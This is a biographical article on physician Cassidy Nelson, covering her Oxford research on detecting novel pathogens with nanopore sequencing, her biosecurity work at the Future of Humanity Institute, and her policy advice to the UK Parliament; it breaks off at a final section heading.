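# Cassidy Nelson: from medicine to biosecurity policy at the Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience

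## Medical training in Australia and doctoral research at Oxford

Cassidy Nelson is a physician who heads biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank that advises governments on extreme risks from artificial intelligence and biology. She trained and practised in Australia, moved into public health, and in 2018 began a doctorate at Oxford on how health systems detect previously unknown diseases. At Oxford she also co-led the biosecurity group at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a now-closed research institute that studied large-scale risks.

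Nelson and her colleagues use "biosecurity" to mean protection against harm from biological agents, whether an outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate. The most extreme of these threats are global catastrophic biological risks, events that could do lasting damage to humanity as a whole. In *Cassidy Nelson on the twelve best ways to stop the next pandemic* (Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Nelson said on 11 February 2020 that COVID-19 was not yet such an event. The world then had a little over 43,000 confirmed cases and more than a thousand deaths. Her interviewer, Robert Wiblin, suggested that a disease that kills more than half its victims would qualify. Nelson thought such an event would need a different response as well as a larger one. She said most health systems already run at 95% of capacity or more, so a plan to isolate patients in hospital beds would fail early, and a country would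 have to find some other way to look after the sick.

### From the wards to biosecurity

Nelson took a science degree in neuroscience and developmental biology and a graduate degree in medicine at the University of Queensland, then a Master of Public Health at the University of Melbourne. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *CLTR appoints Dr Cassidy Nelson as Head of Biosecurity Policy* lists these degrees, and her Oxford biography, the Mathematical Ecology Research Group's *Cassidy Nelson*, agrees. The Oxford biography adds that she had more than five years' experience in hospital and laboratory medicine, communicable disease and "human biosecurity". Neither biography names her employers or gives the time she spent in each kind of work.

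"Human biosecurity" is an Australian term. Australians usually associate "biosecurity" on its own with fruit flies, foot-and-mouth disease and luggage inspections. The country's Biosecurity Act 2015, which replaced a 1908 quarantine law, covers pests and human disease in separate chapters, and uses "human biosecurity" for the chapter on human disease. The term refers to protecting the population from a short list of dangerous infections, including plague, smallpox and yellow fever, by stopping them from entering the country or spreading within it. Health officials with clinical expertise act as human biosecurity officers. They can order a person who may carry a listed disease to isolate, undergo an examination or accept treatment.

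Nelson changed direction in 2016, when she was four years out of medical school and unsure which specialty to choose. She told Wiblin that she had been googling how to have more impact with her career when she found 80,000 Hours, the non-profit careers adviser that produces his podcast. Years earlier, she had read the philosopher Peter Singer in undergraduate classes and become involved with questions of extreme poverty and animal rights. But she had missed effective altruism, a movement that draws on Singer's arguments and tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. An article she found on the site, about how many lives a doctor saves, led her first to public health. Career coaching from 80,000 Hours then turned her towards biosecurity.

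The reason to move from clinical medicine to public health is that a clinician sees one patient at a time, which limits the good she can do in a working life, while a public health measure reaches thousands of people at once. The move to biosecurity depends on expected harm, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the number of people it would hurt. As an invented example, if each year carried a one-in-500 chance of a pandemic that kills 50 million people, the expected toll would be 100,000 deaths a year, even though the actual toll would be zero in almost every year. Nelson also gave weight to the long-term future, which makes prevention more important still, since a bad enough catastrophe would harm generations not yet born.

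This argument has two weaknesses. Nobody can measure the yearly chance of an event that has never happened, so the expected harm is only as reliable as the guess behind it. A large expected harm also does not show that one more researcher would reduce it by much, whereas a doctor can see a patient recover. Nelson did not address the second weakness directly, but much of what she said about funding is relevant to it. The 2009 swine flu pandemic prompted Australia to write a pandemic plan, and the 2001 anthrax attacks prompted the United States to spend billions of dollars on BioWatch, a programme that monitors the environment for biological agents but worked less well than people had hoped. By her account, interest then faded. If attention to rare events always fades, the people who keep working on the problem between emergencies may matter more than their numbers suggest.

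Wiblin was a friend of Nelson's and 80,000 Hours' director of research, which made him a sympathetic interviewer for a story that reflects well on the organisation. Still, the account is Nelson's own, and its dates are consistent with the Oxford biography.

### The doctorate

Nelson joined the Mathematical Ecology Research Group in October 2018. Her supervisors were Michael Bonsall of that group, a population biologist and professor of mathematical biology, and Robin Thompson of Oxford's Mathematical Institute. The mathematics that population biologists use to describe how animals or plants multiply and spread applies fairly directly to viruses. The Good Ventures Foundation, an American philanthropic funder, paid for her scholarship under the Open Philanthropy Project's programme on global risks.

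Her first project was to quantify how much introducing a diagnostic test helps control an outbreak of a new pathogen. Her thesis, *Detection for novel pathogen pandemics* (2023), considers the earlier problem of whether an outbreak would be detected at all. Nelson examined the national surveillance systems of 195 countries and found public evidence of provisions for novel diseases in only a minority of them. For countries that require doctors to report a novel disease, she used each country's reporting threshold to model how long detection would take and how large the outbreak would be by then.

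A rough calculation, not taken from her model, shows why the threshold matters. If a country raises the alarm at three unexplained severe cases, and one infection in twenty becomes severe, about sixty people will have caught the disease by then. For a milder disease, with one severe case in a hundred infections, the number rises to about three hundred.

CLTR described Nelson as a doctoral candidate when it appointed her. She has finished since: Oxford's archive lists the thesis as an awarded doctorate, with a copyright date of 2023 and a deposit date of 11 March 2024. (The "Dr" in earlier pages about her comes from medicine.)

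### Why a PCR test misses a new disease

In early 2020 the standard test for a virus was the polymerase chain reaction, or PCR, which copies a piece of the pathogen's genetic code. The laboratory has to know that piece in advance to make primers, short strands of DNA that stick only to matching sequences on either side of the target. It mixes the primers with material from the patient's swab. Coronaviruses carry RNA, so an enzyme first copies the RNA into DNA. Each cycle of heating and cooling then roughly doubles the target, so *n* cycles turn one copy into about 2ⁿ. Once there are enough copies, the machine registers a signal.

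The number of cycles this takes is the cycle threshold, or Ct. A low Ct means there is plenty of virus in the sample. Because each cycle doubles the amount being measured, a gap of ten cycles means about a thousandfold difference in the amount of virus in the sample.

If the primers have nothing to bind to, the test comes back negative, whether the patient is healthy or has a disease new to science. Before a test can detect a new pathogen, somebody must find the pathogen, sequence it, design primers for it and validate the test. Nelson complained that this always leaves doctors unable to test for a new disease when it first appears.

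Metagenomic sequencing means reading all the genetic material in a sample, with no target chosen beforehand. Nelson was most interested in nanopore machines, which pass a strand of DNA through a tiny hole in a protein and identify each genetic letter from the change in electrical signal. Software then discards the human sequences, which Nelson put at about 98% of the results, and compares the rest with databases of known organisms. A match identifies a familiar infection, and a sequence that matches nothing may belong to something new.

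Nelson said that it takes about 20 days on average to detect an outbreak after the first cases of a new disease, which she called "way too long". If cases doubled every five days, for example, ten cases would become 160 in that time. To detect outbreaks sooner, she wanted sequencing in every healthcare setting, perhaps starting with patients who had unexplained severe pneumonia. This was the first of twelve proposals she made in the interview. Teams had already used sequencing during the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 and on samples from travellers who came home with a fever. By her figure, about 60% of these travellers never get a diagnosis.

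She worried most about errors, which were more common in nanopore readings than in those of other sequencing methods. She also acknowledged that the chemicals were expensive and that an ordinary emergency doctor could not interpret the output.

### The Oxford community study

Testing rules in February 2020 covered people with a link to China or with severe pneumonia, so nobody knew how many mild infections there were. Nelson also said in the interview that she would love to see a cohort study that tested people properly to find out. Within ten weeks she was working on something similar.

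Between 20 April and 17 June 2020, the Oxford study collected throat swabs from 2,714 people in and around the city to estimate how many had the virus and to compare PCR, which detects a current infection; serology, which detects antibodies from a past infection; and nanopore sequencing. In her profile for the University of Oxford, Nelson singled out sequencing as a "pathogen-blind" way to find new diseases. The thesis describes the work as a serial cross-sectional investigation, meaning a series of surveys of a population at different times. It refers to four diagnostic approaches, while the profile lists three, and its abstract does not identify the fourth.

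Comparing tests matters most when an infection is rare. If three of the 2,714 people were infected and a test wrongly flagged one healthy person in 200, it would produce about fourteen false positives and at most three true ones. Bonsall was still working on this kind of problem four years later. According to the summary of his seminar, Bonsall (2024), *Population biology principles and emerging novel pathogen threats*, he would cover the group's COVID fieldwork and the strengths and limits of detection methods for rare pathogens.

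The prevalence estimates appear in the thesis. Gauthier, Nelson and colleagues (2021) published sequencing results for eight of the swabs, along with 35 from Vancouver, in the journal article *Nanopore metagenomic sequencing for detection and characterization of SARS-CoV-2 in clinical samples*. Nelson was the second author and Bonsall the third. All eight Oxford swabs had given a positive or indeterminate PCR result, and sequencing confirmed one of them.

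| Oxford swab | PCR cycle threshold | Human share of reads | Coronavirus reads per million | Sequencing result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P4 | 25.4 | 62% | 3,135 | Positive |
| P5 | 29.9 | 81% | 2.7 | Negative after correction |
| P9 | 31.7 | 54% | 0 | Negative |
| P6 | 34.1 | 39% | 0 | Negative |
| P7 | 35.4 | 88% | 0 | Negative |
| P8 | 38.7 | 79% | 0 | Negative |
| P10 | Indeterminate | 65% | 0 | Negative |
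| P11 | Indeterminate | 28% | 0 | Negative |

P5, which had only one coronavirus fragment, lost its positive result when the team corrected for barcode crosstalk. To save money, the team had attached a short DNA label, or barcode, to the material from each patient and run up to four patients' samples together on one device. Crosstalk occurs when a few fragments end up with the wrong barcode. Two of the eleven blank controls, which should have held no virus, each showed one coronavirus fragment. The team therefore assumed that 0.2% of the coronavirus fragments on a device carried the wrong barcode, and subtracted that many from the counts.

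Across both cities, the corrected test detected 95.2% of infections with a Ct below 30 and 12.5% of those above it. It gave no false positives, but with only five negative patients, the true specificity could be as low as 57%. Sensitivity dropped sharply because the method copies everything in the swab, including human material, which makes small amounts of virus hard to detect. Nelson had told Wiblin that nanopore sequencing needs no copying step, but this protocol had one, with random primers instead of targeted ones. Some of the Vancouver swabs reached Nelson's figure of 98%, but the Oxford swabs ranged from 28% to 88% after a preparation step designed to remove human cells.

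This is a problem for community screening, because a survey of the general public will pick up people early or late in an infection, with little virus in the throat. Seven of the eight Oxford swabs were indeterminate or at a Ct of 29.9 or more. Gauthier and colleagues point out in the method's defence that people with so little virus may be less likely to infect anyone. They also assembled ten complete viral genomes from Vancouver samples with more virus, and could tell the Gamma variant from the Beta variant. The local PCR test could not do this because it looked for two mutations that both variants share.

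The method was slow, however. Preparing a sample took at least 12 hours, and full sensitivity required another 72 hours of sequencing, although a swab rich in virus could yield an answer after an hour or two of sequencing. The study also tested the method only on a virus that was already in the reference database. Nelson wanted the technology in order to detect viruses absent from every database, which is harder and could not be tested with these swabs.

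### Where the method stands in Britain

The review *Nanopore sequencing technology and its applications* still lists a higher error rate among the technology's drawbacks, but reports that these are becoming less obvious as equipment and analysis improve.

The British government has also backed the idea. Labmate Online's *UK to create world-first 'early warning system' for pandemics* reports a partnership with Oxford Nanopore, which makes the machines, to shorten the delay between a new pathogen's arrival in the country and the response to it. Wes Streeting, as health secretary, called the partnership historic. The announcement is close to what Nelson asked for in 2020, but it does not put a sequencer in every emergency department, and there is little sign that British hospitals use the method routinely in 2026. In Oxford, the Ellison Institute of Technology's *A Global Pathogen Detection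 System* advertises a doctoral project within a programme that is still building its monitoring network. Azra Ghani, who holds a chair in infectious disease epidemiology at Imperial College London, writes in *Rising biosecurity threats make shared science and technology critical for pandemic preparedness* that the capacity to detect and respond to biological threats is not keeping pace with the risks.

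## Research at the Future of Humanity Institute

While she worked on her doctorate, Nelson was a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the institute at Oxford in 2005 to study developments that could decide humanity's long-term future, and the university closed it in April 2024.

The Future of Humanity Institute's biosecurity group focused on advanced biotechnology. *Biosecurity Research Group*, the institute's overview of the work, warned that an arms race in advanced bioweapons could threaten human survival and said that better medical countermeasures could greatly reduce the danger. The group's researchers also consulted with the US National Academy of Sciences and the UK Synthetic Biology Leadership Council, served on the board of a gene-editing safety programme at DARPA, the American defence research agency, and directed safety and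 security for iGEM, a student competition in synthetic biology.

Nelson had joined by June 2019, when a magazine biography described her as a research scholar at the institute. She still had that title in February 2020. A year later, when she gave evidence to the House of Lords, the committee's chair introduced her as the group's "acting co-lead". Her published biographies do not explain how she came to hold that post.

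Three colleagues appear repeatedly in Nelson's work from these years. Gregory Lewis wrote *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, a guide to catastrophic pandemics for 80,000 Hours, the careers adviser that had steered Nelson into the field. He thanks her, among others, for discussion and comments, and adds that they may not agree with everything in it. Piers Millett and Nelson both contributed to a horizon scan of bioengineering, an attempt to spot important issues early. Kemp, Adam and colleagues drew on 38 participants to produce its list of 20 issues, which ranged from malicious uses of neurochemicals to crops for a changing climate. Anders Sandberg and Nelson co-authored a mathematical model of who is most likely to cause a biological disaster.

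Outside the institute, Nelson consulted for the World Health Organization and for the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a panel of former American politicians and officials that recommends improvements to the country's biological defences. She also won a place on the Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity fellowship at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Wiblin and Harris reported in February 2020 that the programme had just accepted her, but CLTR gives the year as 2021. Both could be right if the pandemic delayed the programme.

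### Engineered pathogens and hazardous information

In *Engineered pathogens*, an article for the magazine *The Biochemist*, Nelson (2019) argued that controlling access to dangerous samples no longer protects as well as it once did. Only two approved laboratories hold smallpox. But researchers had made a live poliovirus from published genetic data in 2002, and in 2018 two Canadian scientists published their re-creation of horsepox, a relative of smallpox that does not infect people. The price of synthetic DNA had fallen more than 250-fold in ten years. Nelson concluded that biological information may now be a greater hazard than biological material, although she accepted that making a viable microbe still took significant expertise.

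Much of this information comes from dual-use research, which scientists do for good ends but others could use to cause harm. Nelson did not want to stop it. She credited the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, which had alarmed many people, with valuable insight into a disease that killed at least 50 million. She worried about who decides whether to do such research. If 99 out of 100 scientists think an experiment is too risky, the hundredth can still do it and publish, and nobody can then withdraw the result. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse.

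As an invented illustration, suppose that 100 scientists could each carry out a harmful experiment, and that each has a 1% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Nelson wanted oversight at every stage, from the funding application to publication, and universal adherence to shared norms. Universal adherence is a demanding requirement, since a single defector is enough to defeat it. Three of her FHI colleagues had made more specific suggestions the year before in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018). They recommended that scientists anticipate the hazard before starting work, consider how much the result would help good and bad actors, and then disclose it in whatever way most favours the good ones.

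She also wrote a paper with Michelle Nalabandian on bringing the health and security sectors together. In a deliberate outbreak, treating the victims and finding out who caused it are usually the responsibility of different institutions. Nelson and Nalabandian argued for an international mechanism, possibly under the UN Secretary-General, to coordinate the response to events too large for any existing organisation. They also wanted research funders and investors to pay for identifying risks in the work they support, and urged leaders in both sectors to discuss the subject at meetings of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, and at the Munich Security Conference, which seldom focuses on health.

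### The risk chain

As biotechnology gets cheaper, more people gain access to powerful tools. In *Who Should We Fear More: Biohackers, Disgruntled Postdocs, or Bad Governments?* (2020), Sandberg and Nelson examined whether the greater danger comes from the many people with few resources or the few actors with a great deal of power.

Their method was a risk chain, a model that splits a harmful event into steps that must all succeed for it to happen. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) lists the steps in order. An actor starts with an intention, which may be malicious, irresponsible or misguided. The intention leads to a biological idea, the idea to data, and the data to a living organism, which the actor tests and then releases.

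If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the chain is the product of the chances at each step:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N

In a hypothetical process with five steps, each with a 0.5 chance of success, the overall chance of success is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If the chance at each step rises by a fifth, to 0.6, the overall chance rises to about 8%, which is about two and a half times as high.

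Sandberg and Nelson modelled the chance of success at each step as a sigmoidal, or S-shaped, function of the actor's power. Weak actors almost always fail, strong ones almost always succeed, and the chance climbs steeply in between. They also assumed that power follows a power law, so that weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones. If f(x) is the share of actors with power x, and s(x) is their chance of success at a single step, then the likelihood that an actor of power x caused a given event requiring N steps is proportional to f(x) × s(x)ᴺ. The more steps an event requires, the more likely it is that a strong actor caused it.

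In an invented example of how the balance shifts, 10,000 weak actors each have a 0.1 chance of success at every step, 10 powerful actors each have a 0.9 chance, and all of them try once.

| Steps in the chain | Expected successes, 10,000 weak actors | Expected successes, 10 powerful actors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 1 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 10 | 7.3 |
| 2 | 100 | 8.1 |

Sandberg and Nelson found that if an event did occur, the expected perpetrator would be a powerful actor, but that weaker actors can quickly overtake as the number of steps needed for success falls. Powerful actors account for almost every success when there are five steps, but weak actors account for more than nine in ten when there are two. They also found that when the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one does most to hold actors back. They therefore advised keeping the steps difficult and making sure that nobody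 can easily bypass them.

The result indicates who would probably be responsible for an event, but not how likely an event is. It also depends on the steps being independent once power is taken into account, which may not be true in practice. A team that has the right people and a good laboratory for one step probably has them for the next. In the extreme case, where success at one step guarantees success at all the others, five steps with a 50% chance each would have an overall chance of 50% instead of 3%.

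Nobody has good data for the probabilities either, and multiplying them magnifies any error. Walsh (2024), in *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape*, provides an unintended example. He used a study in which OpenAI asked 100 people to write answers to five tasks, each roughly matching a step in a chain. Half had a chatbot as well as the internet. Walsh treated experts' marks for accuracy as probabilities, multiplied them, and got an overall chance of 0.5% without the chatbot and 1.7% with it. OpenAI had found no statistically significant difference between the groups. Walsh acknowledges that marks for a written plan are a poor substitute for the chance of carrying it out. The chatbot also used GPT-4, which is long out of date. He warns more generally that a chain can oversimplify, and that some scenarios skip steps.

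Montague, another researcher with a post at FHI, thought that one step in the chain is vastly harder than the others. In *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* (2023), he concludes that only a well-resourced actor who means to do harm could produce a global catastrophe. He presents this as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson, whom he reads as attributing most of the danger to numerous weak actors. They say nearly the opposite in their abstract, so the two papers agree more than he suggests.

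Montague does differ from Sandberg and Nelson on policy. He would put intelligence-gathering on large, hostile programmes ahead of controls on access to biotechnology, which he thinks do damage by restricting large numbers of people. Sandberg and Nelson's model gives a reason to keep such controls, because those large numbers start to matter if technology removes steps from the chain. Evidence from outside the model is needed to establish whether technology is removing them.

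### Twelve proposals for the next pandemic

Nelson's group sent a submission to Parliament in 2019. When COVID-19 appeared, the group was working on what governments should do about pandemics in general. She went through twelve proposals in her interview for Wiblin and Harris.

The recommendations on science were to introduce metagenomic sequencing, develop faster ways to make vaccines, and fund drugs that each work against many viruses.

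The first proposal on response was a national plan for a severe pandemic of any cause, with a fallback in case normal services stopped working. Existing plans were mostly designed for influenza, for which there was at least a vaccine to adapt. Nelson also wanted governments to study when travel bans are worthwhile, share medical data sooner, look for new pathogens in places such as hospitals and public transport, and rehearse their plans in regular tabletop exercises.

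On oversight, she proposed requiring laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens to disclose accidents, regulating companies that make DNA, and conducting cost-benefit analyses of dual-use research that could create global risks. Her last proposal was to make specific people and organisations responsible for all the others.

Nelson argued for new vaccine methods because vaccines usually take 10 to 15 years or more to develop. Seventeen years after SARS, there was still no vaccine against it. By her account, most candidates had failed the first safety trials, which involve only 20 to 80 people. Companies also had little reason to spend a billion dollars on a vaccine for an outbreak that might never come. Nelson wanted platforms, methods that developers can adapt from one virus to another without starting again. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international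 funder, was aiming to have a candidate ready for testing in 16 weeks and a million doses in 30. She pointed out that nobody had ever done this and that it would still be too slow for the pandemics she worried about most, so she wanted a vaccine in four weeks.

Events soon supported her view on vaccine platforms. An mRNA vaccine carries genetic instructions for a piece of the virus, so developers can change the instructions and keep most of the manufacturing process. Moderna gave its mRNA vaccine to its first volunteer on 16 March 2020, about nine weeks after Chinese scientists released the virus's genome. Britain authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine, also mRNA, on 2 December, nearly 47 weeks after the genome's release, which was far faster than the usual decade but far slower than four weeks.

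In DNA synthesis screening, companies that make DNA to order check what customers are ordering and who they are. Nelson traced the practice largely to 2006, when journalists at *The Guardian* had a short, harmless fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a London address. Many companies then began to screen orders voluntarily. A voluntary system puts these companies at a disadvantage, because they take on costs and turn away business while competitors that do not screen avoid both. Rules that bind every supplier would remove that disadvantage. Screening keeps one step in the risk chain difficult, which matters more if the other steps are getting easier.

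A cost-benefit review of dual-use research is harder to design, because it depends on the chance that an experiment will cause a pandemic, which nobody knows. If an experiment has a one-in-10,000 chance of leading to a pandemic that kills 10 million people, the expected toll is 1,000 lives, and a reviewer might reasonably refuse it. If the chance is one in a million, the expected toll is 10 lives, and a modest medical benefit would justify the work. Reviewers could easily disagree by that much. Still, a compulsory review would at least make researchers state their estimate before the experiment, when somebody can still challenge it.

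### Her early judgements of COVID-19

Nelson's view in February 2020 that the new coronavirus was not a global catastrophic biological risk has held up. The World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, roughly 0.2% of the world's population. This was terrible, but it did not do lasting damage to humanity on the scale the term implies. However, COVID-19 comes closer to meeting the Johns Hopkins center's definition, which includes disasters that governments and companies together cannot control.

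She was also right that countries were unlikely to contain the virus as they had contained SARS, which they stopped after just over 8,000 cases. COVID-19 already had several times as many confirmed cases, and she suspected it was spreading undetected outside China. She thought it might die out after a peak or become endemic, as it did, and return in waves like the seasonal coronaviruses.

Nelson's doubts about quarantine look less sound. China had traced more than 400,000 contacts and closed off whole cities, with little effect on case numbers for days, and she wondered whether "19th century public health just doesn't work". But within weeks China had brought reported local infections close to zero, and it prevented a nationwide epidemic until late 2022, though its measures severely restricted people's freedom and damaged their livelihoods.

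Nelson was more careful about travel bans. Modelling after the 2009 swine flu suggested that stopping more than 90% of travel from the source would delay an outbreak's peak by about three weeks, without reducing the number of people who eventually caught the disease. Bans also encouraged travellers to hide where they had been, and gave governments a reason not to look for cases. She made an exception for islands that could close completely before the virus arrived, but feared that even they would only postpone their outbreak unless they used the time to strengthen their response. New Zealand closed its border to most foreigners in March 2020 and postponed widespread infection until 2022, by which time most adults had been vaccinated.

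## Advice to the UK government and Parliament

The last of Nelson's twelve proposals was to make specific people and organisations responsible for the other eleven. She had already put a version of it to Parliament. In July 2018 the British government published the UK Biological Security Strategy, its first plan to cover natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks together. It put the security minister in charge, with a governance board reporting to a sub-committee of the National Security Council, where senior ministers meet. A year later the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, a group of MPs and peers, opened an inquiry into the government's approach.

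### The 2019 submission

Fifteen people met in Oxford on 23 August 2019 to prepare evidence for the inquiry. They included both of Nelson's doctoral supervisors, Michael Bonsall and Robin Thompson, and her FHI colleagues Gregory Lewis and Piers Millett. Catherine Rhodes came from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Kathryn Millett from the consultancy Biosecure, and Guy Collyer from the Police Crime Prevention Academy. In four hours they cut a list of 46 ideas to eight, and then to four. *UK Government’s approach to emerging infectious diseases and bioweapons* (Nelson, Bonsall and colleagues, 2019) presented those four to the committee.

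They asked the Home Office to appoint a liaison between the biosciences and the security services, a "human bridge" who would build relationships with police, intelligence agencies, universities, companies and amateur laboratories. The FBI already had an agent in this role. They also wanted a Home Office minister to take ultimate responsibility for dual-use research and technology, perhaps with an independent regulator under the minister.

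The other two recommendations were for new bodies. A Biosecurity Leadership Council, with one chair from inside government and one from outside, would bring together everyone with a stake in biosecurity and map the risks. A National Centre for Biosecurity and Biosafety would write guidance for laboratories and change how they report accidents. The group modelled it on the national centre that works to replace and reduce animal experiments, which they credited with changing how British scientists use research animals.

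Nelson and her co-authors thought the 2018 strategy had left nobody responsible for dual-use research. The government had promised a central point of contact for it, but a year later the group could find nobody in the role. Funders, researchers and journal editors were unsure which of them was supposed to check what. Britain also had no law or official guidance on screening DNA orders, thirteen years after *The Guardian* bought its fragment of smallpox DNA. The group noted that a British company, Nuclera Nucleics, was developing a benchtop DNA printer. Such a machine could undermine screening by suppliers, because a laboratory that prints its own DNA doesn't need to order any.

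They also found that the strategy had nothing on the land borders in Northern Ireland and Gibraltar after Brexit, or on possible shortages of medicines. It left out attacks on biological data, although hackers had targeted Genomics England's store of patients' genetic records in 2018. Britain had given £16 million to help other countries detect and control outbreaks, equal to 0.12% of its overseas aid department's annual budget. The group considered this far too little.

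The submission gives no costs and does not estimate how much any of the four measures would reduce the risk. Fifteen people who work on or close to biosecurity were also likely to agree that the field needed more attention. Their more specific complaint, that the government had not filled a role it had announced, does not depend on how large anyone thinks the risk is.

Nelson gave only written evidence to this inquiry. The committee had planned hearings, but the general election of December 2019 ended the inquiry before they took place. A new committee took up the subject in 2020, with COVID-19 as its test case. Nelson was not among the ten witnesses it heard, though Lewis sent in his own submission.

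### A national institute

During the pandemic the government set up the Joint Biosecurity Centre to analyse outbreaks of COVID-19 and advise on alert levels. Nelson and Lewis (2020), in *Proposal for a New UK National Institute for Biological Security*, argued that Britain needed something with a much wider remit. They gave their institute four priorities:

- preventing and countering biological weapons, whether from states or from anyone else, and treating them as a security problem comparable to nuclear weapons;
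- developing better defences, especially "pathogen-blind" tests;
- promoting responsible biotechnology around the world;
- training people and building links between government, universities, charities and industry.

They feared that after COVID-19 the country would prepare for another natural pandemic and little else. They thought an accident or an attack could be worse, because somebody might design a pathogen to spread for a long time before anyone noticed it. They also pointed out a gap between social distancing, which a government can impose quickly but which is not highly effective, and vaccines, which are highly effective but slow to arrive. Closing that gap takes years of research between emergencies, and an agency whose job is to respond to the current outbreak will struggle to find the time.

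Their third priority included "no-undercut" rules, which Bostrom (2020) explains in *Integrated Review*, a submission to the government's review of security and foreign policy. If one funder rejects a project on security grounds, the other funders in the group agree to reject it too, and journals do the same with papers. This directly addresses the unilateralist's curse by shifting the decision from the most permissive funder to the most cautious one, but a single nervous funder could then block useful work. Neither paper includes an appeals procedure.

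Bostrom also asked for a Biosecurity Leadership Council and a liaison officer, and suggested considering a National Institute for Biological Security. By then these were the shared proposals of a research group, not Nelson's alone.

Nelson and Lewis were vague about where the institute would sit. Their summary describes it as "adjacent to the government", but their last section calls it a centre of excellence "within government". An outside body can criticise ministers freely and recruit academics easily, while one inside government is more likely to see secret intelligence about weapons programmes and to get departments to act on its advice. Nelson and Lewis did not propose a budget, staff numbers or any legal powers.

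In December 2020 the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, made up of MPs and peers, came to a similar conclusion in *Biosecurity and national security*. It found a "striking absence of leadership" on biological security and asked for both a task force in the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of government, and a national centre for biosecurity with expertise on the full range of biological risks.

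The committee also recorded a disagreement that affects how much of the institute's work should concern weapons. The government judged a deliberate biological attack a less significant risk than a natural outbreak, and many of the committee's contributors agreed, including Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser. Nelson and Lewis could accept that ranking for now and still give weapons priority, because their argument depends on how bad an attack could be and on biotechnology making one easier over time.

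### Evidence to the House of Lords

On 3 February 2021 Nelson gave evidence to the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning with Rhodes and Opi Outhwaite, a legal academic at St Mary's University. The committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2021) contains the full exchange. The three witnesses agreed about most things. Outhwaite's agreement is better evidence than Rhodes's that the criticisms were widely shared, because Rhodes had co-written the 2019 submission.

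Asked about the 2018 strategy, Nelson said that it described the risks largely correctly but had been poorly implemented. To her knowledge, the government had still not given a minister oversight of dual-use research. Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, added that the strategy's board had apparently met only twice in two years. The ministerial sub-committee above it had disappeared in July 2019, when the government needed the capacity for Brexit. Rhodes pointed out that about a third of the American biodefence strategy from the same period was an implementation plan, while the British strategy had a single page on implementation.

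Besides the voluntary screening of DNA orders, Nelson criticised the limited oversight of how laboratories used equipment they owned. She wanted UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of science, to assess a project's risks before funding it. Debate usually began after publication, which she thought was "many stages too late". Lord Willetts, a former science minister who sat on the funder's board, asked whether the existing Synthetic Biology Leadership Council could do the job of the new council. Nelson supported an FBI-style liaison and better education for researchers, but did not answer his question about the council. Rhodes said it could not do the job because other fields matter too, giving the example that nanotechnology that helps deliver a drug could also help deliver a weapon.

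Lord Rees, the astronomer, doubted that anyone could enforce such rules, and compared the task with enforcing drug laws worldwide. Nelson replied that keeping the steps in the risk chain difficult would not stop every bad actor, but would leave far fewer capable ones. Rhodes said this approach was limited because export controls cover equipment and materials, and someone can get around them by sending data across a border.

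Nelson was disappointed by the shortage of COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic and by how little anyone knew about how the virus was spreading in the community. She thought the government had hesitated to bring in private laboratories, a decision it could have prepared for. South Korea, which had an outbreak of the coronavirus disease MERS in 2015, had expanded testing quickly. The Joint Committee had already found evidence for her point in Exercise Cygnus, the largest pandemic exercise of the decade. The 2016 exercise involved more than 950 people but skipped the detection stage, so nobody had rehearsed mass testing.

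Cygnus was an influenza exercise, and Nelson repeated her complaint that planning had concentrated on influenza. Planners could have predicted a new infection whose basic traits they would have to learn as it spread. She now feared that Britain would end up with a very good coronavirus plan and again be unprepared for something else.

Nelson had been wary of travel bans the previous February, but she now said that British border controls had come "too little, too late". Outhwaite was more forceful. In her field, which grew out of animal and plant health, the standard order is to keep a disease away from the border, then stop it at the border, and only then try to contain it inside the country. She felt that Britain had gone through these stages in reverse. Outhwaite also praised the vaccination programme, and Rhodes praised the public's willingness to follow strict rules for so long, neither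 of which Nelson mentioned.

Nelson said that Britain had no robust system for monitoring pathogens in people or animals, and proposed metagenomic sequencing for both. She reminded the peers that the 2007 outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease began with a laboratory leak. Outhwaite said that wildlife is the hardest to monitor because nobody owns most wild animals, so no farmer or company has a reason to pay for testing them, and because the law deals with particular species and diseases and gives no general basis for looking for new ones.

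The witnesses differed most over institutions. Each had to choose one recommendation. Nelson chose a new institute or centre to assess and prepare for every kind of biological threat, because a response agency would not be enough. Outhwaite wanted an integrated biosecurity law, now that Britain had left the European Union and much of the old legislation had gaps. Rhodes preferred to strengthen local health services and community links, which help in any emergency. Earlier in the session, she had called it an odd time to create new institutions, since they might be built around COVID-19 before anyone had learned its lessons. She was referring to the government's new health bodies, but her warning also applies to Nelson's proposed institute.

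Three weeks later the government replied to the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy. The reply, in the committee's *Biosecurity and national security* (2021), does not commit to a national centre. Ministers pointed to their new health protection institute, the sort of response body that Nelson had just told the Lords would be insufficient. They did say that they were reviewing who should be responsible for biosecurity, and that it would be unwise to commit to a new approach before they had learned all the lessons of the pandemic.

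### *Future Proof*

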